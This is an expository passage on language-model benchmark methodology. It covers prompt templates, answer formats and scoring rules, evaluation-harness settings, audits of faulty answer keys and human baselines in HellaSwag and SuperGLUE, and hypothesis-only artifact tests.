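*PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the purpose-built tool that the contributors used. A prompt in this tool is a function that takes a data record and returns two texts, the input and the target answer. At first the team let people write these functions as ordinary program code, which was flexible but hard for others to analyse. A fixed set of rules would have been easy to analyse but couldn't cover the variety of datasets, so the team settled on Jinja, a templating language that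 web developers use to fill pages with data. In each template, three vertical bars separate the input from the target, and a separate field lists the permitted answers so that an evaluator can score each of them.

Reviewers checked every template before it entered the pool. Each had to state the task in natural language that an adult without special training could follow. The target had to contain only the answer, so a lead-in such as "The answer is" belonged in the input. The team asked for five to ten varied templates per dataset and encouraged contributors to list the permitted answers in some of them, since early trials suggested that this helped. In one inventive template for the Quora question pairs, the writer poses as a site administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

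Some templates in the pool pose a different task from the original, such as writing a suitable question for a given passage and answer. Webson and colleagues used these templates in training but not in evaluation, because the scores would not have been comparable with anyone else's. A template can also contain a condition, and the program skips any item if the condition leaves its prompt empty. Two templates for the same dataset may therefore be scored on slightly different sets of items, which is worth checking before comparing them.

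### One prompt or the median of many

T0 was tested with several templates per dataset, so it had a score for each template. Webson and colleagues reported the median and the interquartile range, which is the difference between the scores a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking. Suppose ten templates give accuracies of 50, 52, 53, 55, 60, 61, 62, 64, 66 and 75. The median is 60.5, and the interquartile range is 64 − 53 = 11. A team that reported only one of these scores could truthfully publish a result as low as 50 or as high as 75.

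They did this partly because the range shows how much a model depends on wording, which was one of the things they wanted to study, and partly because they wanted a strictly zero-shot score. Finding the best template requires testing the candidates on items with known answers, so the labels influence the result even though the model is given no solved examples. Even if all ten templates are equally good, one will score highest by luck.

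Brown and colleagues reported one prompt per dataset for GPT-3. They say that on some tasks they used labelled development items to choose the number of solved examples or the scoring rule, but they do not mention choosing the wording that way. Webson and colleagues suspect that they did. When they ran GPT-3 on RTE with ten templates, the published one scored 58.8% and the other nine had a median of 53%, close to chance. This gives the suspicion some support, but it comes from one dataset, and the rerun also fell short of the published 63.5%, so something besides the template may have differed. If they are right, the comparison between the two models favours GPT-3, because it compares a tuned prompt with a typical one.

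The median has its own weakness, because it depends on the pool of templates as much as on the model. Volunteers wrote these templates, and no one knows what population of prompts they represent. Adding five clumsy templates would lower the median without any change in the model. Someone who plans to tune a prompt before using a model would learn more from the best template's score, provided the template was chosen on one set of items and scored on another.

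### Three ways to read an answer

Every inference item can use the same three answers, "yes", "maybe" and "no". Most multiple-choice tasks have different options for each question, so the options can be presented in more ways. Gu and colleagues use a school science question that asks what the Earth's core is mainly made of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

| Format | What the model reads | What the evaluator uses |
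|---|---|---|
| Lettered | The question, the four options labelled A to D, then "Answer:" | The probabilities of the four letters |
| Cloze | The question, then "Answer:" | The probabilities of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" |
| Written answer | The question, with or without the options | The text that the model writes |

In the lettered format, the model has to compare the options and match its choice to the right letter. The evaluator needs only the probabilities of four single tokens, which come from one pass through the model, and the length of the options doesn't matter. A model that can correctly complete a sentence about the core with "iron" can still fail if it hasn't learned the multiple-choice format, because it also has to connect iron with the letter B.

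The cloze format is close to a base model's usual task of continuing a text. On tasks such as HellaSwag, where the options are continuations of a text, the evaluator can also drop the words "Question" and "Answer", as Gu and colleagues do. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models in both formats and found average gaps of up to 36 points, with cloze scores higher on some tasks and lower on others.

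A hybrid format lists the lettered options in the prompt but scores the full text of each option. Once the model has seen the list, the first word or two usually identify the option, and the remaining tokens have probabilities near one. Length therefore lowers an option's score much less than in the cloze format.

Both formats need access to the model's probabilities. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues point out that many commercial models are available only through interfaces that give little or no access to them (*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, 2024). An outside evaluator then has to let the model write a response and score that text. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but it requires a rule for finding the answer in the response.

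### Finding the answer in written text

Programs usually extract the answer with a regular expression, which is a text pattern to search for. Models might answer the question about the Earth's core with "B", "The answer is (B)", or "A common guess is magma, but the core is mostly iron." All three are right, but a program that takes the first free-standing capital letter from A to D would mark the last reply as A. A program that searches for "The answer is" would find nothing in the bare "B".

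Evaluators try to reduce the problem by putting solved examples in the prompt, so that the model copies their layout, or by restricting which tokens the model may produce. The extraction pattern can still fit one model's usual answer format better than another's. As Biderman and colleagues observe, a reader who has neither the extraction code nor the model's outputs can't tell a wrong answer from a right one in an unexpected form. The settings for generating text also affect the score. Two runs on the same items can produce different scores if the program samples tokens at random in proportion to their probability, but they normally won't if it always takes the most likely token.

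In free response, where the model sees no options, the evaluator must extract the model's answer and then judge whether it matches the key. If the key is "iron" and the model writes "mostly iron, with some nickel" or "Fe", an exact string comparison marks both answers wrong. The best automatic tools for judging whether two phrases mean the same thing are themselves language models, so evaluators accept the crude comparison, use one model to grade another, or pay people to grade. Multiple choice avoids this problem, which is a large part of why it is so common.

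### Four rules for scoring an option's text

In the cloze format, an option's probability depends on its length and on how common its words are. Evaluators use four rules to deal with this. Here *x* is the prompt, *c* is an option, and *u* is a neutral prompt such as "Answer:" with no question before it.

Raw: log P(*c* | *x*)

Per token: log P(*c* | *x*) / number of tokens in *c*

Per character: log P(*c* | *x*) / number of characters in *c*

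Pointwise mutual information (PMI): log P(*c* | *x*) − log P(*c* | *u*)

In each case the option with the highest value wins. An example item from Lee and colleagues shows how the rules can disagree. A man puts bread in a toaster and pushes the lever down, and the text continues "Moments later, he". The right ending is "takes out the toasted bread." (29 characters, including the space in front), and one of the wrong ones is "starts driving." (16 characters). Suppose the right ending has seven tokens and a log-probability of −14.5, or −21.0 after the neutral prompt. The wrong one has three tokens and a log-probability of −9.6, or −11.0 after the neutral prompt. These log-probabilities are invented.

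| Rule | "takes out the toasted bread." | "starts driving." | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −14.5 | −9.6 | Wrong ending |
| Per token | −2.07 | −3.20 | Right ending |
| Per character | −0.50 | −0.60 | Right ending |
| PMI | 6.5 | 1.4 | Right ending |

The raw rule selects the shorter, wrong ending because its natural log-probability is 4.9 higher, which makes it about 134 times as probable. Dividing each log-probability by the ending's length reverses the result.

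PMI measures how much the context raises an answer's probability. The toaster context makes the right ending about 665 times as probable as it was after the neutral prompt, and the wrong one only about four times as probable. The same correction would give the right answer on the MacGregor item. If "yes", "no" and "maybe" have probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.01 without the item, and 0.30, 0.10 and 0.06 with it, then "maybe" has become six times as probable, while "yes" has become only 1.2 times as probable and the probability of "no" has halved.

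Holtzman and colleagues proposed a version of PMI in which the neutral prompt fits the task, for example the single word "because" for questions about causes. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may well put most of its probability on "bathtub", a correct answer that isn't among the options. Phrases for the same thing have to share probability, so an option with many common synonyms is at a disadvantage against one with few. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. Under the raw rule, a model can score "Canada" above "U.S. of A." as the most populous country in North America, even though it would score "USA" above "Canada".

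With the largest GPT-3, their rule gave the best or equal-best score on 10 of 16 datasets. They also tested the explanation on COPA, the SuperGLUE task about causes and effects. They reversed each item so that the model scored the same sentence after each of the two options. With only one sentence to score, nothing competes with it. They report that the raw rule then does better, but their figures support this only weakly. Across eight models, it improved on four, stayed level on one and got worse on three, including the largest. PMI often works, but the evidence that it works by removing competition between synonyms is weaker.

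The length rules have a less exact justification. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that an option's length in tokens is a rough measure of how improbable it is in general, so dividing by length would do roughly what PMI does by subtraction. Dividing by length can also overcorrect, because a long stock phrase contains many tokens that are almost certain once the phrase has begun, and these raise its average score whether or not the phrase answers the question.

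### Which rule for which task

HellaSwag is the clearest case of a task that suits one scoring rule. In experiments by Holtzman and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 scored 57.6% on it with the raw rule, 77.2% with the per-token rule and 53.5% with PMI. They think this is because many of the wrong endings are odd in any context. An odd ending also has a low probability after the neutral prompt, so PMI subtracts the oddness that would help the model reject it. If they are right, the higher score partly reflects the model's ability to notice strange text, and is not by itself a good reason to prefer the per-token rule here.

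The scoring rule can also distort a comparison between models. Webson and colleagues found that T0 did worse than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, and attributed this to the instructions in their templates. Without the instructions, T0's median rose from 33.65% to 57.93%. Brown and colleagues reported 78.9% for GPT-3, but they scored answers per token, whereas Webson and colleagues used the raw rule throughout, for simplicity. By the raw rule, GPT-3 gets 57.6%, about the same as T0. The prompts may not have been identical, so this doesn't prove that the models were equally good, but the scoring rule could account for most of the remaining gap.

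Brown and colleagues used the per-token rule for most tasks and a form of PMI for three datasets where it did better in development. Gu and colleagues compared all four rules on 15 base models and then fixed one for each task, which prevents developers from choosing whichever rule gives a particular model the highest score. For every model, the per-character rule was best on HellaSwag, and PMI was best on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions whose answers often contain unexpected words.

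Gu and colleagues use the raw rule for BoolQ, although the per-character rule was best for nearly half of the models. They rejected the per-character rule because its benefit comes from the accident that "yes" has one more letter than "no". Suppose that "no" has a log-probability of −0.70 and "yes" −1.00. The raw rule gives "no". Dividing by the number of letters gives −0.35 for "no" and −0.33 for "yes", so the answer changes to "yes". If the evaluator also counts the space before each word, the values become −0.23 and −0.25, and the answer changes back to "no". Gu and colleagues therefore specify that the space counts wherever the per-character rule applies.

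### Why "none of the above" breaks the cloze format

In the cloze format, no scoring rule can fix a question whose options refer to one another. For example, a question might ask for the capital of Australia and offer Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "none of the above". The lettered format puts all four options in the prompt, so a model that can produce the answer, Canberra, can also detect that it is missing and choose the fourth option. The cloze prompt contains only the question. The probability of "none of the above" then depends on how often people write that phrase after similar questions, and it would be the same if Canberra were one of the options.

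Holtzman and colleagues concede that PMI has the same limitation because it also scores each option alone, and they give "all of the above" as an example. The problem also affects questions that begin "Which of the following", because the prompt leaves out the list. Often this matters little, as with the question about the Earth's core, which makes sense without its options, but a question that asks for the best of four imperfect descriptions doesn't make sense without them. Gu and colleagues give this as one reason cloze scores lag behind as strong models approach a perfect score.

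### The settings inside evaluation software

Few researchers write this code themselves. Many use the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program from the research group EleutherAI, which stores each task as a short configuration file. The file specifies the dataset, the template, the answer strings to score, the position of the right answer and the metric. Biderman and colleagues, who develop the program, switched a science benchmark from cloze to lettered format by changing only two lines, the template and the list of answer strings. Either version can appear in a paper under the same benchmark name.

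Few readers would think to ask about the placement of spaces in a prompt. Most models have one token for "B" at the start of a line and a different one for "B" after a space. If a prompt ends with "Answer:" and a space, the model has to continue with the token for the bare letter, which rarely follows a space in training data. The harness therefore ends the prompt at the colon and moves the space into the answer. Gu and colleagues also put a space before each label in the list of options, so that each label and the matching answer letter are the same token.

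The harness takes solved examples from a set reserved for them if the task has one. If not, it uses training items, or validation items if there are no training items, and takes other items from the test set only as a last resort. Brown and colleagues drew examples at random from the training set for every test item. Gu and colleagues picked five by hand for each task, checking their quality and avoiding unbalanced sets, such as four answers of A and one of B.

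Some models, including Google's Gemma, also need a special token at the start of a text. If an evaluator leaves it out, the input differs from what the model was trained on, and the score may be a poor measure of its ability. The harness reports accuracy under the raw rule as "acc" and accuracy adjusted for answer length as "acc_norm". Biderman and colleagues define length in bytes. In plain English text, each character is one byte, but an accented letter or a character from another script can take several.

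Researchers disagree even about how to compute the final average. Biderman and colleagues say that the correct MMLU score averages over all the questions, as the benchmark's own script does, and that averaging over the 57 subjects instead changes results by several points. Gu and colleagues average over subjects, as Meta does, to give each field equal weight. They computed both averages for their 15 models, and the two never differed by more than 1.6 points. For those models at least, the choice matters less than Biderman and colleagues suggest, though 1.6 points is enough to change the ranking of two models with close scores.

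When practices conflict, the harness follows what most developers of large models do rather than the benchmark's official code. Biderman and colleagues argue that developers are hard to persuade, and that copying their procedure is the only way to get comparable numbers because many don't release their models. The drawback is that the companies with the most to gain from a high score have the most influence over how everyone computes it. The harness's defaults also change. It ran MMLU in the hybrid format before version 0.4.0 and now compares letters, so a paper that names the harness without its version leaves the test format unclear.

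## Audits of the questions, the answer keys and the human baselines

Changing the template or scoring rule cannot fix an item whose key is wrong. Researchers who have read the items in HellaSwag and SuperGLUE found wrong keys in both. Their estimates of how many HellaSwag items are faulty range from about a third to all, largely because they counted different things as faults.

### Three audits of HellaSwag

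In 2023 Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had people check 300 random items from HellaSwag's validation set, which many researchers use for testing because the test set is private. In one item, men are playing lacrosse on a large green field. According to the key, they "are running side to side of the ield playing lacrosse trying to score". One of the endings marked wrong is that they "are in a field running around playing lacrosse", which is just as likely and has no typo.

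The checkers counted an item as faulty if another ending seemed at least as good as the official one, or if they could rule out a wrong ending without reading the context. They found 107 faulty items, or 36%.

In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to annotate all 10,042 HellaSwag validation items. They used it in a first round to check grammar and sense, and in a second to check whether the official answer was plausible and whether other endings were equally good.

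| What Claude reported | All items | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical context | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Ungrammatical right ending | 6.1% | 11.7% | 3.4% |
| Nonsense in at least one wrong ending | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| Another ending as good as the official one | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| No sensible ending at all | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Official answer wrong | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

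Chizhov and colleagues blame the ungrammatical ActivityNet contexts on GPT, but GPT wrote only the wrong endings. The contexts are human-written video captions, some of them in poor English ("People is around the field"), and they stop after the subject of a sentence. Claude may have counted the unfinished sentence as an error, which would help explain why the rate is as high as 95.7%.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure. It used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions, and every HellaSwag item broke at least two. One rule is to state the question clearly before the options. HellaSwag items have no question, only a text to continue, so the whole dataset may break that rule by design.

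Sampling error explains little of the disagreement, since the margin of error on Surge AI's 36% is only about 5 points either way. The definitions explain more, because Surge AI didn't count bad grammar in the context as a fault, while Claude reported it in nearly every ActivityNet item. The annotators also seem to have had different standards. One of Surge AI's two criteria was that a reader could rule out a wrong ending without the context. Nonsense in the ending should often make that possible, and Claude reported such nonsense in 84.5% of items. The human checkers may have been lenient, or Claude may have called some endings nonsensical because they didn't fit the context, even though wrong endings aren't supposed to fit it.

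Chizhov and colleagues told Claude the official answer in both rounds, so that their results wouldn't depend on whether Claude could solve the items. But an annotator who knows the official answer can easily find reasons to accept it, so the 3.7% rate of wrong keys is probably too low.

Balepur and colleagues checked how far such model judges can be trusted by comparing them with two researchers experienced with multiple-choice tests. On benchmark items, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on whether an item broke a given rule 81% of the time. A judge that never reported a violation would have agreed 74% of the time, because most items obey most rules. On exam questions written for students, GPT-5 agreed 87% of the time, compared with 93% for a judge that never reported a violation. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdicts more often than expected by chance on both sets (kappa was 0.50 on the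 benchmark items and 0.30 on the exam questions), but many of its individual verdicts were wrong.

### What wrong keys do to the highest reachable score

A model that always gives the right answer loses a point wherever the key is wrong. Where several endings are equally good, it can only guess which one the key names. If a share *e* of the items have a wrong key and a further share *m* have *t* equally good answers, its expected score is

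ceiling = 1 − *e* − *m*(1 − 1/*t*)

Claude's figures for HellaSwag imply a ceiling of 1 − 0.037 − 0.211/2, or about 86%, if each tied item has two good endings. People scored 95.6% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%, which would not have been possible if the tied items had really been coin flips.

So Claude must have called endings equally good too often, unless people and GPT-4 had some other way to pick the official one. They might have done it by telling human writing from GPT's. If they didn't, the human score limits how many ties there can be. People lose half a point on average on each two-way tie, and they lost only 4.4 points per hundred items. Even if every key were right, at most 8.8% of the items could be true ties, less than half of Claude's 21.1%.

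If the 3.7% figure is right and there are no ties, the ceiling is 96.3%. GPT-4 scored a point below that in 2023, so HellaSwag has almost no room left to measure improvement in stronger models.

Wrong keys also shrink the differences between models. On a task with two options, a model gains a point on a wrongly keyed item only by making a mistake. If it is truly right on a share *a* of the items, it will score

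(1 − *e*)*a* + *e*(1 − *a*)

Suppose 5% of the answer keys are wrong. A model that is truly right 99% of the time will score 94.1%, and one that is right 89% of the time will score 85.1%, so the 10-point gap between them shrinks to 9. Wrong keys account for 4.95 of the 5.9 points the better model loses, so most of the apparent errors of a very strong model will be errors in the benchmark.

A model can exceed the ceiling if it has learned to make the same mistakes as the annotators. This is plausible on SuperGLUE, where the top systems trained on thousands of items from the same sources as the test.

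### Disputed keys in SuperGLUE

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked for faulty items in five SuperGLUE tasks. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo". The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, but the answer key is "yes".

One MultiRC question is how old an art collector was when he died. He died at 81, but the answer key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct and "81" and "80" as incorrect, so nobody could judge all four answers correctly by reading the passage.

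Some of their other complaints are less convincing. In a CommitmentBank dialogue, a speaker says of a writer's books, "I don't think they've ever made a movie, do you?" The hypothesis is that they have made a movie, and the official answer is False. Declerck and colleagues think it should be neutral, because the speaker doesn't know. But the official answer is defensible, because CommitmentBank is about what the speaker believes, and people who say "I don't think so" normally mean they believe the opposite.

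For WiC, the word-sense task, the team gave six items to 25 participants at a conference in Copenhagen, and the majority disagreed with the answer key on three of them. Participants voted 18 to 7 that "picture" had the same sense in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself", but according to the key, the senses differ. Six items are too few to estimate an error rate, and some participants may not have been native English speakers. But the votes do show that whether two uses of a word share a sense can be a matter of opinion.

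Declerck and colleagues present examples rather than a count, so it isn't possible to calculate a ceiling for SuperGLUE as there is for HellaSwag.

### Who the humans were

The paper mainly challenges the claim that models had become "superhuman" at understanding language. By 2023, the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard. The table compares the human baseline with the best result on each task among the top five systems. Scores for CommitmentBank and MultiRC are F1.

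| Task | Who answered | Pay per hour | Items answered | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Five crowd workers per item | $23.75 | 100 of 3,245 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CommitmentBank | Five crowd workers per item | $23.75 | 100 of 250 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA | Five crowd workers per item | $23.75 | 100 of 500 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | Four native speakers | Not stated | All 166 questions | 81.8 | 89.6 |
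| ReCoRD | 2,257 crowd workers in total | $3.60 | All 10,000 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE | Five crowd workers per item | $17.00 | 500 of 3,000 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | Four people | Not stated | 300 of 1,400 | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| WSC | Five crowd workers per item | $23.75 | All 146 | 100.0 | 98.6 |

Wang and colleagues collected the human scores for BoolQ, CommitmentBank, COPA and WSC themselves and took the other four from earlier papers. Their workers practised on up to 30 items and saw the official answer after each one. Only workers who completed at least five items and scored at or above the median could go on to the real test. For RTE, workers practised on 20 items and needed 65% to qualify. The systems had far more items to train on, at least 250 for every task.

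The best systems lead on five of the eight tasks, but several of the differences are too small to be reliable. On BoolQ, the human score of 89 comes from 100 items and has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the best system is only 3.4 points ahead. The human leads are no more reliable, since a perfect score on 100 COPA items is compatible with a true accuracy of 97%, which would put people behind the best system.

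The teams also combined the answers in different ways. For most tasks the human score is the accuracy of a majority vote, while for WiC it is the average of the individual scores. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right 94% of the time. Real people tend to get the same hard items wrong, so a vote would help less than that. Still, a vote would probably have given people a clearer lead on WiC, and a typical single worker would probably have scored below 89 on BoolQ.

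Item selection made a high human score likely on at least one task. SuperGLUE's version of CommitmentBank includes only items on which more than 80% of the original annotators agreed.

Low pay may have hurt the human score on ReCoRD, as Declerck and colleagues suggest, but we can't tell from the table because the tasks differ in so many other ways.

MultiRC appears to offer the strongest evidence of superhuman performance, with the best system 7.8 points ahead of humans. But the team also found two MultiRC answers with the same meaning, one marked correct and the other incorrect. A system might have learned which phrasings the annotators tended to accept. Careless human annotators would produce the same gap, though, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

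### What a fair comparison needs

Declerck and colleagues recommend that, at a minimum, people and systems answer the same items. They also want benchmark builders to train annotators properly, pay them well, and report who they were and how their answers were combined. They recommend publishing each person's answers so that others can recompute the human score by a different rule or look at the best and worst annotators separately. Training and test items shouldn't come from the same documents, and both people and systems should explain their answers.

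Declerck and colleagues also cite Nangia and Bowman's results on GLUE items where all five workers gave the same answer. On these items the gap between people and systems was more than 3 points wider in people's favour. Choosing items on which people agree tends to raise the human score, which weakens this evidence. It is more telling that on some tasks the systems scored lower on these items than on the full test set. Declerck and colleagues take this as a sign that the systems had learned quirks shared by the training and test items.

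Giving people more training would not make the comparison entirely fair either. Someone who practised on 9,000 BoolQ items would also learn the annotators' habits, so their score would partly measure agreement with those annotators. It makes more sense to decide first what the human score is for, since testing untrained readers shows whether the task is clear, while testing careful experts gives a better estimate of the highest achievable score.

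Declerck and colleagues conclude that in 2023 there was no good evidence for or against superhuman language understanding.

### Reviews of how benchmarks are made

Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, drew up a 12-point checklist for benchmark builders from problems reported in earlier papers. By their assessment, SuperGLUE meets six points:

- a clear definition of the tasks
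- a mix of domains and genres, with limitations stated
- quality control of the texts
- systematic variation of surface features
- an open evaluation method
- baselines, including human performance

It fails the other six criteria. It lacks detailed information about the annotators and the sources of the texts, and it covers only English. It uses material that models may have memorized, its builders didn't encrypt the test data, and it doesn't allow free-form answers. WinoGrande, a larger set of pronoun puzzles, meets five of the criteria.

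The lack of other languages limits what SuperGLUE's score covers but doesn't make it wrong, because its builders said they were testing English. The missing information about annotators is more serious, because without it outsiders can't tell a disputed item from a careless answer. The checklist covers how a team designed and documented a benchmark, not how well it did each step, so SuperGLUE passes on quality control and human performance even though Declerck and colleagues found serious weaknesses in both.

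The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues shows how common such problems are. They searched 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 for keywords, screened the matches with a language model, and had experts read the papers that remained. Only 14 of the 2,189 keyword matches were from 2018 or 2019, so the review mostly describes benchmarks newer than SuperGLUE and HellaSwag.

Only 32.4% of the reviewed papers compared models with a human baseline. In 27.0% of them, the benchmark's builders chose at least some items because they were easy to obtain. The reviewers give the example of an exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

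Few of the papers used statistical tests, and such tests wouldn't catch item errors anyway. A significance test can show that a 1-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of items, but the lead could still depend on flawed items, because resampling the data doesn't correct a wrong answer key.

### Finding faulty items from the models' answers

Reading thousands of items is slow and often requires experts. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, first look for items with suspicious patterns in many models' answers, then have people read only those items.

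Their starting point is the usual practice of summing up a model by its average score. If the average really captures everything the benchmark reveals about a model, then the items must measure a single ability, and the chance that model *i* answers item *j* correctly is

P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the item's difficulty, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. This is the Rasch model, from research on educational tests. It implies that better models are more likely to get each item right, so success on any item should correlate with success on the others.

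Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 overall, and only the two weakest are marked correct on one item. The correlation between success on this item and the overall score is −0.87. A likely explanation is that the answer key is wrong and the three better models gave the true answer.

Truong and colleagues applied this idea to nine benchmarks, including several MMLU subjects but neither HellaSwag nor SuperGLUE. For each benchmark, experts read the 50 items with the most suspicious correlations. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of these items were faulty. In some MMLU questions, someone had removed the right answer when cutting the options from five to four. Others referred to a missing photograph.

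The 84% is the share of faulty items among the most suspicious ones, not among all items in a benchmark. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article about the work, reports that as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid, but the paper's figure of about 5% is for questions in a single benchmark, the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K.

The method misses a wrongly keyed item if every model gives the true answer, because all of them are marked wrong and the correlation needs variation in their scores. It can also flag a sound item that needs a skill otherwise strong models lack. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

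They also found that the fault is sometimes in the grading. They had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K items as scored in HELM, and people checked the results. About 30 items were invalid, roughly 28 of them because of grading problems, such as a program that accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". An auditor who read only the questions and answer keys would have found about two. HellaSwag avoids this type of error when the evaluator compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible endings.

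### Rescoring models on cleaned items

Removing bad items can greatly change how models rank. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before an earlier team revised the items, and second from the top afterwards. Strong models often have nearly equal scores on an easy test, so a few percent of faulty items can decide their order.

Balepur and colleagues found a similar effect across their 12 benchmarks. Models scored lower on items with several writing errors, and dropping the items with errors changed the models' ranking more than dropping random items did. Items with errors may be harder for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that the errors lowered the scores.

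In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2026) audited three tests of social reasoning and found duplicate items, ambiguous wording and implausible answers. They then retested five models, from GPT-3 to o1, on cleaned versions. Scores often rose, but the researchers argue that better reasoning wasn't the cause. Some rise is to be expected, because a good model loses points on items with wrong answer keys, and removing those items raises its score. More worryingly, small changes to the phrasing or available context still had a large effect on performance, so clean items alone don't make a score stable.

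Repairs can also introduce faults. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra options, written by a language model, that were meant to be wrong. Balepur and colleagues found that accuracy was lower on MMLU-Pro, but that some of the added options were implausible and others were correct. Lower scores after a repair therefore do not alone show that the test has improved.

### Why an audit can't show which cues a model uses

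An audit may find no faults because it checked the wrong things. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes seven faults in its own team's audit software, including one the team introduced while repairing another. The software had produced believable numbers throughout, despite these faults. None of the ten results in the final comparison met the team's own standard for confirmatory evidence.

Even a perfect audit would describe only the items, not how models answer them. Claude reported a nonsensical wrong ending in most HellaSwag items, but that doesn't show that any model uses the nonsense to eliminate options. An item that looks flawless to a person may also contain a statistical pattern that a model can use, as happened when BERT solved SWAG.

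Chizhov and colleagues expected models to have to guess on the roughly 400 HellaSwag items where Claude found no sensible ending, which would give a score of about 25%. But when they tested two 32-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 chose the official ending on 70% or 83% of these items, depending on how it had to answer, and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 chose it on 75%. The models may have recognized the least bad ending, noticed which one a person had written, or seen the items during training. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that removes part of the item, such as the context, and measures how far the score falls.

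## Experiments that hide part of the question

A partial-input test hides a part of each item that a model should need to answer it, such as the passage in a reading task or the context in HellaSwag, and checks whether the model still beats chance. Without the context, nothing should favour one of HellaSwag's four endings over the others. If a model still picks the correct ending much more than a quarter of the time, the endings themselves contain clues to the answer.

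A model that still picks the right option when part of the question is hidden may be using an annotation artifact, such as a favourite word of the people who wrote the right answers. It may also be using general knowledge that makes one option likelier whatever the question was, or it may have memorized the item in training. Accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so most of the researchers who ran such tests also looked for the cues the model might be using.

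### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

The best-known early results, from 2018, concern textual inference. SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on those sentences without the captions, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly, while always giving the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, the classifier scored about 53%, against a baseline of about 35%.

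One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The workers wrote that there are at least three people on the dock (true), that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family (possible), and that she is not taking money for any of them (false). Each sentence shows a common habit. For true hypotheses, workers made the caption vaguer, using "animal" instead of "dog" or "at least" instead of an exact number. For possible ones, they added a purpose or a cause. For false ones, they often used a negation or wrote that someone was asleep, since a sleeping person can't be doing what the photo shows.

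The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their example, about two dogs in a field, used "animals outdoors" in the true hypothesis and "to catch a stick" in the "might be true" one. Length also helped predict the label, because half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were of the "might be true" kind.

The 67% figure overstates the share of items with a usable cue, because the classifier also gets some items right by chance. Correcting for this lowers the figure to about 50%.

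Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network scored 69.0% on SNLI, and on six of the ten datasets it did better than always guessing the most common label. The cues varied a lot between datasets. In the SNLI sentences they counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. In another dataset, a program had made many of the false hypotheses by swapping words, and the cue seems to have been bad grammar. In samples of 50, 88% of the sentences the model correctly labelled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled not entailed.

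On a third dataset, the model without premises scored 86.6%, while the best published result with premises was 80.6%. The model had learned that "Experts were sentient" is probably true and "The campaign was sentient" is probably false. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different category of bias, because the pattern comes from the real world rather than from the annotators' habits. Still, an item that a model can answer from plausibility alone doesn't test whether the model can draw a conclusion from a text.

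A low score in a partial-input test can also mislead, because it doesn't always mean the dataset lacks cues. On a set of pronoun puzzles much like SuperGLUE's WSC, the hypothesis-only model scored at chance. Each hypothesis repeats the whole original sentence with the pronoun filled in, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", so the model saw almost all of the puzzle. It failed because the puzzles were too hard for it. The best published system, which saw both sentences, scored 49.5%.

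*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also predict labels from the hypothesis alone when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on these hypotheses did much better on data from other language models than on SNLI, so the models may share writing patterns.

### Reading without the passage, or without the question

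In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) applied the same idea to reading tests. They either gave each passage a random question or replaced the passage with gibberish that contained the candidate answers, then trained existing models on the altered items.

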